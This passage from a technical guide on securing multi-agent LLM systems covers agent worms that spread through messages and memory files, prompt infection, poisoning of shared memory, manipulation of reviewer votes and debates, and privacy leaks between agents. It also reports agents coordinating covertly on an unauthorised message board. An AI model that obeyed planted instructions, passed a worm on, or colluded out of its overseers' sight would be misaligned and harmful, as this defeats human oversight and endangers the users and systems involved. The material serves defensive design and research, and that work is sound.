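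An agent that can create other agents can give them more authority in total than it has itself, even if each one's scope is a subset of its own. Suppose the payments agent may spend up to €10,000 and creates ten helpers, each with the same limit. Together, the helpers can spend €100,000. The software should deduct each helper's allowance from the parent's budget and limit how many helpers an agent can create.

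Temporary agents can also improve security. In *APPA* (2026), an agent that needs to read untrusted content creates a disposable copy of itself to do the reading. Software checks the copy's tool calls before they run, and the copy can return its result only in a restricted format. The parent never reads the original text. But the copy starts with the parent's context, including anything private in it, so keeping that information private depends on the checks on outgoing calls.

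### What the rules cost

Triedman and colleagues observe that multi-agent systems get much of their value from trying another approach when the first one fails. Any rule that stops a fake error from changing the plan will sometimes stop a real one too. If a supplier sends its invoice as a password-protected file and the permitted route has no step for unlocking it, the system has to give up or ask someone.

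A fence requires more design work, because an agent that loses the payment tool when it reads a bill cannot pay the bill. The designer has to give the payment to another agent or to a fresh session, and this hand-off needs its own scope and record. *APPA* offers a less rigid arrangement, in which the parent agent can keep working normally while a copy of it reads, but designers have to specify which results the copy may return to the parent.

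Both designs also need ongoing maintenance. Goswami's design requires a new registration whenever someone changes an agent's prompt, tools or settings, and companies change prompts often. Patil's design requires an accurate list of permitted calls for every outside system, and the lists go out of date as those systems change. An entry that is too broad brings back the unnecessary authority, while one that is too narrow blocks legitimate work. The checks themselves are fast, taking about 20 milliseconds per step in Patil's prototype.

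These drawbacks matter little in the invoice system because nearly every invoice goes through the same steps. The steps are harder to predict for an assistant that researches unfamiliar subjects or repairs software. Its designer could let the agents choose from many routes while they only read, but require a fixed route or a person's approval for running code, sending data out or spending money. If this produces dozens of approval requests a day, the designer should narrow the task, because people who see that many will soon approve them without reading.

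## Limiting what spreads through messages and shared memory

Narrower permissions limit what one hijacked agent can do, but an attacker may be able to hijack many. An agent reads hostile text, acts on it and repeats it in its output. Other agents read that output, immediately as a message or weeks later from shared memory, and some of them do the same.

Spread is the number of agents that hostile content reaches. Persistence is what remains once the source has gone, such as a line in a memory file. A control can stop one without affecting the other, as Zha and Wang (2026) found in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, where a worm is text that gets each agent to pass it on without further help from the attacker. When the agents could not send messages, the worm stayed in the first agent's files but reached no other agents. It spread without persisting when they could send messages but not write files.

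### How far one case spreads

Suppose each compromised agent sends the hostile text to *k* others, and each of those complies with probability *p*. Each compromised agent then compromises *R* = *kp* others on average. If *R* is below 1, the average number of newly compromised agents falls each round, and one compromised agent leads to an average total of 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*), including itself.

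| Contacts (*k*) | Chance of compliance (*p*) | *R* | Expected total from one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.2 | No limit in this formula: the spread can grow |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

An *R* above 1 makes a large outbreak possible but not certain. With four contacts and 30% compliance, the spread dies out about 60% of the time, because the first few agents may all refuse. A single test in which the attack dies out is therefore weak evidence that a large outbreak can't happen.

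The formula doesn't account for overlapping contacts. In a group of five agents that all write to each other, the second compromised agent mostly writes to agents that the first has already reached, so the formula overestimates how many agents will be compromised.

It can also predict too few, because it counts each contact once. Suppose a compromised agent writes to the same three colleagues every day for ten days, and each message has an independent 30% chance of working. Each colleague is then compromised with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and *R* rises from 0.9 to 2.9. Text saved in memory has this effect because an agent can keep sending it for as long as it stays in a file. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by counting contacts over the whole time an agent stays compromised. Cleaning up compromised agents sooner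 therefore also lowers *R*.

Whether an agent complies with a harmful request depends heavily on how the request is presented. Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 workplace scenarios in three versions: an ordinary task, an open request to do something harmful, and a half-finished piece of harmful work with an instruction to continue. One model, GLM-5.3, did harm in none of the ordinary tasks, 20% of the open requests and 55% of the half-finished ones. Across the four models in the main test, the rates were 0–5% for ordinary tasks, 10–90% for open requests and 40–95% for half-finished work. Each scenario ran only once per version. A model with weakened refusals wrote the unfinished work, so real hand-offs may be less persuasive. The experiment covered only one hand-off and did not show harm spreading through a chain of agents.

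When the researchers shortened the unfinished work they gave to a smaller GLM model, the model did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the work still contained a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 where it did not. This exploratory result suggests a simple precaution. A hand-off can include what an agent has found but leave out any action it was about to take. The next agent then has to propose the action itself and get permission for it.

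### From Agent Smith to agent worms

The early demonstrations were simulations. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that could process pictures. In each round, the software paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and sent it to the other with a question. The other agent answered and saved the picture. The researchers altered one picture, optimising the changes so that agents would choose it whatever they planned to discuss, then ask harmful questions and give harmful answers. They put this picture in one agent's album, and after 27 to 31 rounds nearly all the agents were asking and answering harmfully.

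Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the picture, *β* the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks the question, and *γ* the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. Gu and colleagues derive

d*c*/d*t* = *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc*.

The factor 1 − *c* is there because sending the picture to an agent that already carries it adds no new carrier. The rate is divided by 2 because only half the agents ask questions in any round. A carrier keeps the picture for 1/*γ* rounds on average, so *R* = *β*/(2*γ*), and the spread dies out if *β* ≤ 2*γ*. In the simulation, agents lost pictures because albums had a fixed length and new pictures pushed out old ones. A designer can get the same effect by limiting how long agents keep what they receive. However, all million agents in the simulation ran the same model, which made it easier for one picture to work on all of them.

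In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) planted text that made an agent drop its task, do a job suited to its tools and copy the text into its output. They tested it on applications whose agents worked in a fixed order. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent received only part of the earlier conversation than when all agents shared the full history. With partial histories, one agent that ignores the text can stop it from spreading, because the next agent no longer receives it through a shared history.

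They also let 10 to 50 agents chat in random pairs, with one of them compromised at the start. The planted text reached every agent by about the fifth turn in the group of 10 and by about the eleventh in the group of 50. Each agent recalled its three highest-ranked memories. The ranking depended partly on an importance score that the model assigned, and the planted text manipulated that score. Without the manipulation, the number of compromised agents soon fell to zero. A model that reads untrusted text should therefore not decide how highly that text ranks in memory.

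By 2026, researchers were attacking software that people use. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), first titled *ClawWorm*, tested a worm on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in an isolated network. An OpenClaw agent loads its instructions from text files at the start of each session, and it can edit those files. The worm prompts the agent to add lines to one of them. In later sessions, the agent carries out the attacker's task and passes the lines on to other agents it encounters.

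Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as successful if the lines were in the file, the attacker's task ran after a restart, and the agent then repeated the lines in a new conversation. Of 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 40% with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. The most reliable route, an add-on that one agent recommended to another, worked in 82% of its trials. In a separate test, all 90 compromised agents still had the lines in their files after five restarts.

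The worm was tracked through chains of agents for up to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops when it spread through an add-on and 4.1 when it spread through a web page, since both deliver an exact copy each time. When each model had to write the text out again, the wording became vaguer and chains averaged 3.0 hops.

Assuming five contacts per agent, Zhang and colleagues estimate *R* at 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for Minimax and 2.0 for Kimi. Real networks would probably have lower values, because the worm got up to three attempts at each agent and no people were present to notice anything odd. For GLM-5, the extra attempts raised success from 48% to only 56%, whereas three independent attempts would have raised it to 86%. An agent that resists once is apparently likely to resist again, so the ten-day calculation above gives an upper limit.

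Zha and Wang's worm passed through three agents in a row, even when the agents ran on different frameworks. These frameworks often wake an agent at intervals to check a file of pending tasks, so text planted in that file takes effect without anyone sending a message. The two models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the worm's instructions every time, but both are old and the paper does not give the number of trials.

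### Fewer links and narrower messages

Removing contacts lowers *R* directly. Zhang and colleagues projected that, among 40,000 agents with five contacts each, cleaning half of all compromised agents in every cycle would still leave 37% to 58% of the population compromised, depending on the model. With one contact each and an average success rate, the same cleaning would end the outbreak. In the invoice system, using ordinary software to pass routine invoices along removes the orchestrator's links for most of the day's work.

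This fails if agents can reach each other through channels that are not on the map. Wu and colleagues examined 14 setups that companies and researchers use to test agents on separate tasks. In one, two agents in separate containers (isolated environments on the same computer) could exchange text over a network that the software connected by default. Switching off the receiving container's network blocked the exchange.

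Reports about OpenAI's agents prompted the audit. Agents with separate tasks had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. An investigation that Wu and colleagues cite counted roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu and colleagues do not know how the agents found the board, but one possible explanation is a hidden link between the agents' test environments. A designer can test for such links by writing a random marker from one agent's environment and checking whether another agent's environment can read it.

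Cutting links also does nothing about the links that remain, and one may be enough if it leads to the payments agent.

Messages with fixed fields make agents less likely to follow malicious instructions, because a field that accepts only an amount cannot carry a worm. Similarly, software can check an untrusted file on an agent's behalf and return only an error code or a yes or no, so the agent never reads the contents. But a false value in the right format, such as a fraudster's account number, still passes, and so does anything in an open comments field.

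### Labels that survive a summary

Lee and Tiwari tested the simplest kind of provenance label, a marker in the text that identifies it to the next agent as written by another agent. The marker did not stop the spread by itself, but it worked well when combined with other defences. It depends on the receiving model paying attention to it, and hostile text can cause the model to ignore it.

Labels also tend to disappear when an agent summarises what it has read. Zha and Wang avoid this by having software attach the label to the agent as well as to the text:

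1. The software labels all content from outside as untrusted.
2. An agent that reads untrusted content becomes untrusted too.
3. Everything that agent then writes gets the label, including summaries in entirely new words.
4. The software refuses to load an untrusted file into an agent that can send messages, change shared files or take other high-risk actions.
5. If an agent has to read something untrusted, such as an email, the software blocks those actions afterwards or requires approval for them.

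No model can remove a label. Removing one requires a fixed software check, a verified signature or a person's approval. Restarting an agent with an empty context also removes the agent's own label.

Designers should not rely on summaries to remove hostile text. The text in AgentWorm faded as models rewrote it, but Zha and Wang used three models to optimise text to survive summarising and paraphrasing, and it kept more of its effect than ordinary text did. They report this only as a trend, without figures.

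They also prove that under their rules no worm can be written to a file, read back and then acted on. The proof assumes that software controls every relevant read and every high-risk action, that labels survive restarts, that the system starts clean and that only mechanisms outside the model remove labels. An agent with direct access to the disk would break the first assumption. In tests on one framework, the rules stopped all the researchers' own attacks. They report that normal work continued but give no measurements.

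The untrusted label may end up on almost everything. In the invoice system, the mail reader gets the label when it reads its first email of the day, and so does any agent that reads its reports. Employees would then have to clear labels all day to get invoices paid. Labels also miss failures that begin inside the system. In the Australian experiment with the nonexistent contact list, the agent that created the empty file had not read anything hostile.

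### Who can write to memory

OpenClaw already has controls that could stop a worm from persisting. Zhang and colleagues tested two of them with four models. The first control blocks all but a few harmless commands, and the second is a sandbox that discards every file change when the session ends.

| Stage | No control | Commands blocked | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worm's lines stay in the file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
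| The attacker's task runs after a restart | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| The agent repeats the lines in a new conversation | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Blocking commands turned agents into what the researchers call asymptomatic carriers, which do no visible harm but still pass the worm on. An operator who watched only for harmful commands would think the problem was over.

The sandbox broke the cycle because nothing lasted until the next session. It may not stop a worm from spreading within a session. The last test used a fresh conversation, so it did not check this, and Zha and Wang's worm spread without writing any files. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could analyse had the sandbox switched on.

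Written instructions helped less. The strictest one told agents never to change their own files because of a message, web page or add-on, and it reduced successful attacks from 65% to 37%. The instruction and the worm's lines ended up in the same file. The model gave them equal weight and often followed the worm's lines because they were more specific.

A sandbox that discards everything loses information the agents should keep. Zha and Wang propose different rules for different kinds of memory. Only an administrator can change the files that define an agent's role and rules, and never while the agent is running. Notes for a task expire when the task's time is up. Anything meant for long-term memory first goes into quarantine, a separate store that no agent loads automatically. Software then releases an entry only if it has an approved format, source and scope, carries little authority and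 has an expiry date. Commands, permission changes and standing instructions have no approved format, so they stay out of long-term memory.

Format checks on quarantined entries do not catch a false fact in an approved format. The fraudster's account number would pass every such check, so it should stay in quarantine until an employee has phoned the supplier. Requiring an approved format also makes memory less flexible, because an agent cannot save a useful observation that fits none of them.

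The test for releasing an entry from quarantine matters as much as the quarantine itself, and a correct answer is weak evidence that the rest of the entry is safe. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a compromised agent that solves its tasks correctly but plants text in its answers. Because the team succeeded, the shared memory keeps the full record word for word, and later teams read the planted text as useful experience.

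Checking entries one at a time can also miss instructions that are split across entries. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker can divide an instruction among several documents in a shared knowledge base, so that it is complete only when an agent retrieves them together.

Restricting who can write to memory directly may not be enough either. Chu cites an attack, MINJA, that planted entries in an agent's memory through ordinary queries, with an injection success rate of 98.2%. That figure measures only planting, and the share of planted entries that later cause harm may be lower. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that carry over between sessions, so a designer has to write such a test. It could plant an entry, restart the system, give a different agent an unrelated task and check whether the entry affects the result.

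None of these rules repairs a memory that is already poisoned. Deleting the original entry leaves any summaries that other agents made from it.

### Blocking, loops and call budgets

Hostile text can also stop a system from working. CORBA, an attack that blocks one agent after another, is the subject of the one main study of shared resources in the review by Yang and colleagues. According to Wu and colleagues, it uses harmless-looking instructions to make agents repeatedly send each other unproductive messages. A filter for dangerous content has little to detect, because the harm comes from the repetition.

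Loops can also start by accident. If two agents each answer every message they receive, the exchange never ends. If every agent forwards each message to three others, the tenth round alone contains 3¹⁰ = 59,049 messages.

A call budget limits how many times the agents working on a task can call a model or a tool. It should cover the whole task, including calls made by any helpers the agents create. If processing an invoice normally takes 12 calls, a budget of 30 leaves room to handle some problems but still ends a loop within minutes. When the budget runs out, the software should report the task to a person, because an automatic retry could start the loop again.

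A budget does not prevent harm that takes only a few calls. The hostile invoice needed hardly more steps than a genuine one, and a worm may need only one message per contact. An attacker can also exploit the budget by making agents waste calls until a genuine task has none left. Separate budgets for each supplier stop one supplier's invoices from using up everyone's calls, but they help less against a fraudster who writes under many names.

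### What protection does to cooperation

An agent that distrusts every unusual message is hard to compromise but also hard to work with. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. Seven agents ran a simulated chemistry laboratory, and an attacker sent a malicious message to one of them. The attack succeeded if an agent told the laboratory's robot to run a reaction that caused an explosion.

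The researchers compared a general safety instruction with a "vaccine", a false memory in which the agent had already refused a malicious request. Each protection had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses or stays wary, and an active one, in which it also works against the spread. To measure cooperation, they gave individual agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many the agents followed.

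| Protection | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the agents safer but much less cooperative. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the active instruction prevented every explosion, but the share of harmless requests that agents followed fell from 91.7% to 16.7%, a drop that testing only security would have missed.

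The vaccines had almost no effect on cooperation, so protecting agents does not always make them less cooperative. Their advantage in security is less certain. Each average covers 180 runs, and the active vaccine beat the active instruction by only four runs. The passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o mini, which failed in half its runs with or without it. The models all date from 2024, and the attacks were simple.

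Following odd requests is also only a rough measure of cooperation, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge. A designer would learn more by counting how many ordinary tasks the whole system completes with each control on and off. That test would also show when controls enforced by software hold up work, which they can do even though they don't make agents suspicious. For example, if a supplier really has changed banks, its new account number stays in quarantine and its invoice goes unpaid until someone makes the phone call.

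## Designing votes, reviews and other group decisions

Adding a second reviewer agent, or having five vote, improves safety only if the added agents would reject some of what the first wrongly approves. If they all make the same mistakes, the extra approvals add only cost and false confidence.

Suppose five reviewers each judge 80% of invoices correctly and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, at least three of the five are right with probability

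10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94.2%.

This figure falls if the reviewers share their errors, or if an attacker captures some of them and makes them always wrong.

| Five reviewers, each normally right 80% of the time | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 94.2% |
| All five make the same errors | 80.0% |
| One captured, the rest independent | 81.9% |
| Two captured, the rest independent | 51.2% |
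| Three captured | 0% |

A single captured reviewer leaves the company paying for five agents and getting roughly the accuracy of one.

Reviewers can lose their independence by sharing a model, prompt or source of information, by persuading each other, or by coordinating in secret. You can't tell from the vote count whether any of this has happened.

### Different models, same mistakes

Using models from different developers is a less effective remedy than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. A majority vote would have scored about 94% if the models' errors had been independent, but it scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all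 nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes. If *k* voters' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent voters. The nine models had *φ* = 0.391, which gives 2.18 votes. However many similar models a company added, it could never get more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Keeping only the best model from each developer made things slightly worse, at 1.93 votes.

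People often disagree about questions of this kind, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were worth only 1.99 votes in a test with clearer answers, where they chose the better of two chatbot replies.

Brand names also don't reliably show which models will fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. In the same study, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any link between them.

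For two reviewers with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on bad invoices, and a correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the chance that both miss a bad invoice is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study pairs drawn from 15 open models. In one set of tests, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For two reviewers that each miss 10% of bad invoices, that would reduce joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Two reviewers from the same family that each miss only 7% would jointly miss 2.8%. In the actual tests, pairs from different families accepted the same false claim slightly less often than same-family pairs under one method of reading verdicts (8.9% against 9.8%) and slightly more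 often under another (8.9% against 8.4%). A designer should therefore choose reviewers for accuracy first and variety second.

Measuring correlations only between pairs of models can also make a large panel look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and counted the questions that all of them got wrong. These made up 5.2% of a set of maths problems, about 2.5 times what the pairwise correlations predicted. The shares were 7.9% for programming tasks and 12.7% for science questions without multiple-choice answers. The maths figure rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. No voting rule can correct these errors, because no voter has the right answer. The same problem arises when every reviewer approves a bad invoice.

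### What discussion does to a vote

Letting reviewers talk before they decide could help, since one may have noticed something the others missed. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Convinced Whom?* with three small open models. Three copies of the same model answered a question separately, then read each other's answers and reasoning and answered again. In the control condition, each copy reconsidered its answer for the same number of rounds without reading the others'.

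Three rounds of debate raised accuracy over a simple vote on the first answers by about one percentage point for two of the models, and by an uncertain half point for the third. Debate also made the agents 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more likely than the control to agree unanimously on a wrong answer. In a longer test, on questions where the agents had initially disagreed, three debaters were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, while agents that reconsidered alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10.

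Much of this was the minority adopting the majority's answer. When a group began split two to one and ended unanimous, it settled on the majority's initial answer in 73% to 83% of cases. Agents did not always reason their way to a new answer. Batra and colleagues forced agents to answer immediately after reading the others' messages. Of the agents that went on to change their answer in the debate, 49% to 65%, depending on the model, already gave the new one at this point. A transcript full of good reasons is therefore weak evidence that those reasons determined the outcome.

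Using models of different abilities doesn't solve the problem. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that agents often gave up correct answers for wrong ones, and that debate could lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. However, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that overturning a wrong consensus was uncommon but, when it happened, contributed more to accuracy than any other kind of change. Discussion can therefore be worth having, provided that a lone dissenter doesn't simply give in.

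A hostile member can exploit this willingness to agree. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, put one agent into a debate to argue coherently and confidently for wrong answers. The agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10% to 40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Letting agents retrieve documents sometimes strengthened the attack, because it made bad arguments look more credible. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably help, which *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) had also found with earlier models. Defense is more promising if the system can identify the malicious agent or discount its answers. *Among Us* (2026) tested malicious models on ten datasets, and its countermeasures recovered most of the lost performance, though it warns that attackers who adapt may do better than the ones it tested.

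An agent can mislead the others without being malicious. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated what was wrong with plants in photographs. Grok-4.20 was among the least accurate and changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, but another model cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing its own verdict. Irrelevant details can also affect a group's decision. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, a team leader had an adviser that argued for wrong solutions. The standard prompt warned the leader about misleading advice, but the outcome still depended heavily on the order in which agents spoke and even on their names.

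Researchers have also shown that models can coordinate covertly through messages that look ordinary to everyone else. Yang and colleagues point out that harmless-looking messages therefore can't prove that agents judged independently, and that secret coordination is hard to distinguish from the effects of a shared model or source. Designers shouldn't rely on a monitor to catch such coordination. It is safer to prevent reviewers from exchanging free text before they decide, and to ensure that no number of approvals can substitute for a fact from outside the group.

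### True reports that lead to a false conclusion

Reviewers who judge separately and honestly can still all be wrong if an attacker chooses what they read. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with rumours from six real news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. The attackers' agents had to make other agents believe a false rumour using only true posts. One agent drafted a story from the posts, another selected and ordered fragments to suggest a connection between unrelated events, and a third tested whether the result was convincing and rejected false statements. Several fake accounts then published the fragments among ordinary posts.

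Agents playing neutral analysts read the feed and reported what had happened. Hu and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if an analyst adopted the false account. On average, 74.4% of attempts succeeded against eight commercial models and 70.6% against six open ones. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 42.4%. Asking two of the open models to reason step by step made them slightly more vulnerable, probably because they put more reasoning into connecting the fragments.

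The analysts' conclusions then went either to a majority vote or to a judge model that could also read the original posts. Both accepted the false account more than 60% of the time, although the judge did slightly better. The vote failed because every analyst had read the same feed. The judge saw the same selected posts, along with several confident explanations of them.

The attackers did better when they divided up the work. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full team succeeded in 77.0% of attempts, compared with 26.8% for a single attacking agent. The posts may not all have been strictly true, because the drafting agent could use vague wording and a language model decided what counted as false. Most of the models are also old. Neither limitation changes the mechanism, though, because a careful person can also draw a false conclusion from a misleading selection of facts.

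A fraudster could send the company a genuine press release about a supplier's merger and a genuine notice that the supplier's bank is closing a branch. An invoice with a new account number would then seem plausible, although neither document mentions a change of account. Hu and colleagues suggest tracing each conclusion back to its evidence and flagging any causal link that no source supports, but they did not test this. A simple version would require the reviewer to cite a record that directly states the deciding fact.

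### What Byzantine fault tolerance guarantees

Byzantine fault tolerance addresses a narrower problem. Its classical limit is that fewer than a third of the members may be faulty, so a group of *n* can tolerate *f* faulty members if *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. A group of seven can therefore tolerate two faulty members, whatever those two do, including staying silent.

The number comes from how much the sets of members behind any two decisions must overlap. Faulty members may never reply, so the honest ones must be able to decide after hearing from *n* − *f* members, which is five out of seven. Any two sets of five share at least three members. At most two of those are faulty, so at least one is honest, and an honest member won't support two conflicting decisions. If the group tried to tolerate three faulty members, it could wait for only four replies. Two sets of four might share just one member, and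 that member could be faulty.

This guarantees that the honest members agree, but not that they are right. If a false account gets into the supplier register, seven honest reviewers can follow the protocol and all approve the payment. A reviewer that relies on the register is not faulty in the protocol's sense, so one false entry can mislead all seven without any of them counting toward the two faults the design allows for.

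*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language-model agents often tolerate more malicious members than the classical limit allows. On school maths problems, groups of seven kept their consensus in most layouts with up to six malicious members. The theorem still holds, because it concerns what a protocol can guarantee against any possible behaviour. Agents can also check a sum themselves, and when six of seven members are malicious, consensus among the honest members is trivial because there is only one. A reviewer can't calculate a supplier's bank account number, so the company shouldn't expect the same resilience.

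A group may also fail to reach a decision. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested whether agents could settle on a number when some of them were Byzantine. The main failure was not reaching agreement, which was much more common than agreeing on an invalid value. Any group decision therefore needs a safe default for when the group can't agree. For an invoice, the default is to leave it unpaid and tell a person.

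The guarantee no longer holds if an attacker can add members. A group of seven can tolerate two faulty members, but adding a hostile one makes three faulty out of eight, and a group of eight can still tolerate only two. A captured reviewer able to create voting helpers could break the guarantee from inside the company. Yang and colleagues note that any claim about the tolerable share of bad members depends on the rules for who counts as a member, which are much harder to enforce in an open network, where one attacker can join under many names or take over an agent with a good reputation.

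### How the invoice system should decide

The company should first have software, rather than the reviewers, answer every question that has a definite answer, such as whether the order exists, whether the amount matches and whether the account is the one an employee confirmed by phone. The reviewers can then concentrate on questions of judgement, such as whether a vague description fits what the company ordered, or whether two differently worded invoices charge for the same work.

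If the company adds a second reviewer, it should give that reviewer different evidence. The first could check the invoice against the register, and the second could check it against the warehouse's delivery records, which the records agent cannot edit. A different model is also worth using if it is about as accurate.

The company can find out how much the second reviewer adds by giving both reviewers a set of invoices it knows to be bad and counting how many of the first reviewer's misses the second one catches. If each reviewer misses 10% of the invoices and 8% get past both, the second catches only a fifth of the first one's misses. If their errors were independent, it would catch nine-tenths. The set has to be large, because the first reviewer would miss only about 20 of 200 bad invoices.

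Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to detect shared errors without knowing the correct answers. The company could ask each reviewer whether a delivery matches the order and, in a separate session, whether it fails to match. A reviewer that answers yes to both must be wrong once, and if both reviewers do this on the same invoice, they share an error. The check misses cases where both consistently give the wrong answer. In their tests, it revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes.

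Each reviewer should submit its first verdict and supporting evidence before it can read anyone else's, and software should store these submissions where no agent can edit them. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, similarly propose that evaluators score answers independently instead of following a leader that might be malicious. Software should also count the verdicts, because an agent that summarises them could leave out a rejection.

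If the reviewers disagree, a short discussion may help, but a reviewer should be allowed to change its verdict only if it cites a document it had not read before. The discussion should also leave out names, roles and reputations. In the experiments by Batra and colleagues, agents gave more weight to the same message when its sender supposedly had a strong track record, and an attacker can easily claim one.

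For dangerous actions, such as a payment to a new account, one rejection should be enough to stop the action. If two of the five reviewers from the start of this section are captured and the other three make independent errors, a majority vote would stop 51.2% of bad invoices, while a veto would stop 99.2% (1 − 0.2³). If all five make the same errors, the veto stops no more bad invoices than a single reviewer would.

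However, vetoes can also block good invoices. If five honest reviewers each wrongly reject 20% of good invoices, independently of one another, only 33% get past all five (0.8⁵). With two reviewers, 64% do. A captured reviewer could also block every payment. The company should therefore limit vetoes to actions that are hard to reverse, and have a person settle each veto.

The list of voters should be fixed before an invoice arrives, in settings that no agent can change. The orchestrator shouldn't choose which reviewers handle a particular invoice, since a hijacked orchestrator would pick the most lenient ones. Helpers that a reviewer creates can advise it but should not vote. Two copies of one model with the same prompt and documents should count as one voter.

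These measures would help against an inflated invoice, or one for goods that never arrived, but not against the fraudster's €8,400 invoice if the real supplier has delivered the furniture. The order, the amount and the delivery record would all be genuine, so stopping that payment still depends on the software's check of the account number.

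## Keeping private information from leaking between agents

A reviewer that reads the original invoice, the delivery record and the requester's name is harder to fool, but it also has more information it could leak. A company that checks only a system's final answers will miss many leaks, because internal messages can also carry private information to an agent, log or outside service that should not have it.

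### Leaks that the final answer hides

In one healthcare system, a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then gave the user an appointment confirmation that contained no sensitive data. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) describe this case in *AgentLeak* and measure how common such leaks are. They wrote 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task came with 29 private fields, and the agents needed only three of them. Five models did each task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. A run counted as a leak if a field the task did not require appeared in any of the places below.

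| Where the private data appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Does not apply | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Does not apply | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Dividing the work reduced leaks in the final answers, possibly because the coordinator had a more structured prompt. But in 41.7% of the two-agent runs, private information leaked into the messages or memory and not into the final answer. A check on final answers would therefore miss about 60% of the runs that leaked (41.7 ÷ 68.9). El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that such a check misses, but it is a share of all runs.

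The leaks did not require an attacker, because the models passed on more than the task called for. Messages leaked private information in 69.3% of runs without an attacker and in 66.3% of runs with the strongest kind of attacker. Across the five models tested, all of them now old, the rate for messages ranged from 28.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% with Mistral Large.

This is a strict definition of a leak. A coordinator that sends an unnecessary diagnosis to a worker agent in the same hospital breaks the principle of sharing only what is needed, which some privacy laws impose, but no outsider has seen the data yet. El Yagoubi and colleagues also distinguish this internal exposure from disclosure to an outsider. The exposure becomes a breach if someone hijacks the worker or reads its logs, or if the worker sends the data elsewhere. In a smaller test with 100 tasks per model, agents sent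 unneeded private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of tasks.

Filtering the final answer does not stop leaks through the other channels. In a separate set of tasks, a filter cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. Instructions to protect privacy reduced leaks in final answers to 19% and internal leaks only to 29%. Filtering the internal messages and memory worked much better against internal leaks, reducing them from 31.5% to 2.4% in a test of 120 tasks.

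### Harmless answers that add up

Compositional leakage occurs when someone works out a private fact by combining answers that are each harmless. A filter on every message can miss this leak because no single message contains the fact.

Suppose an employment agency supplies the company with a temporary bookkeeper, and an employee in another department wants to know what she earns. He asks three agents in the invoice system one question each:

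- From the records agent, he learns that all the timesheets for order 417 come from Maria Lind. Employees need this to chase missing timesheets.
- From the payments agent, he learns that the company paid €6,000 for order 417 in May. Managers need this for their budgets.
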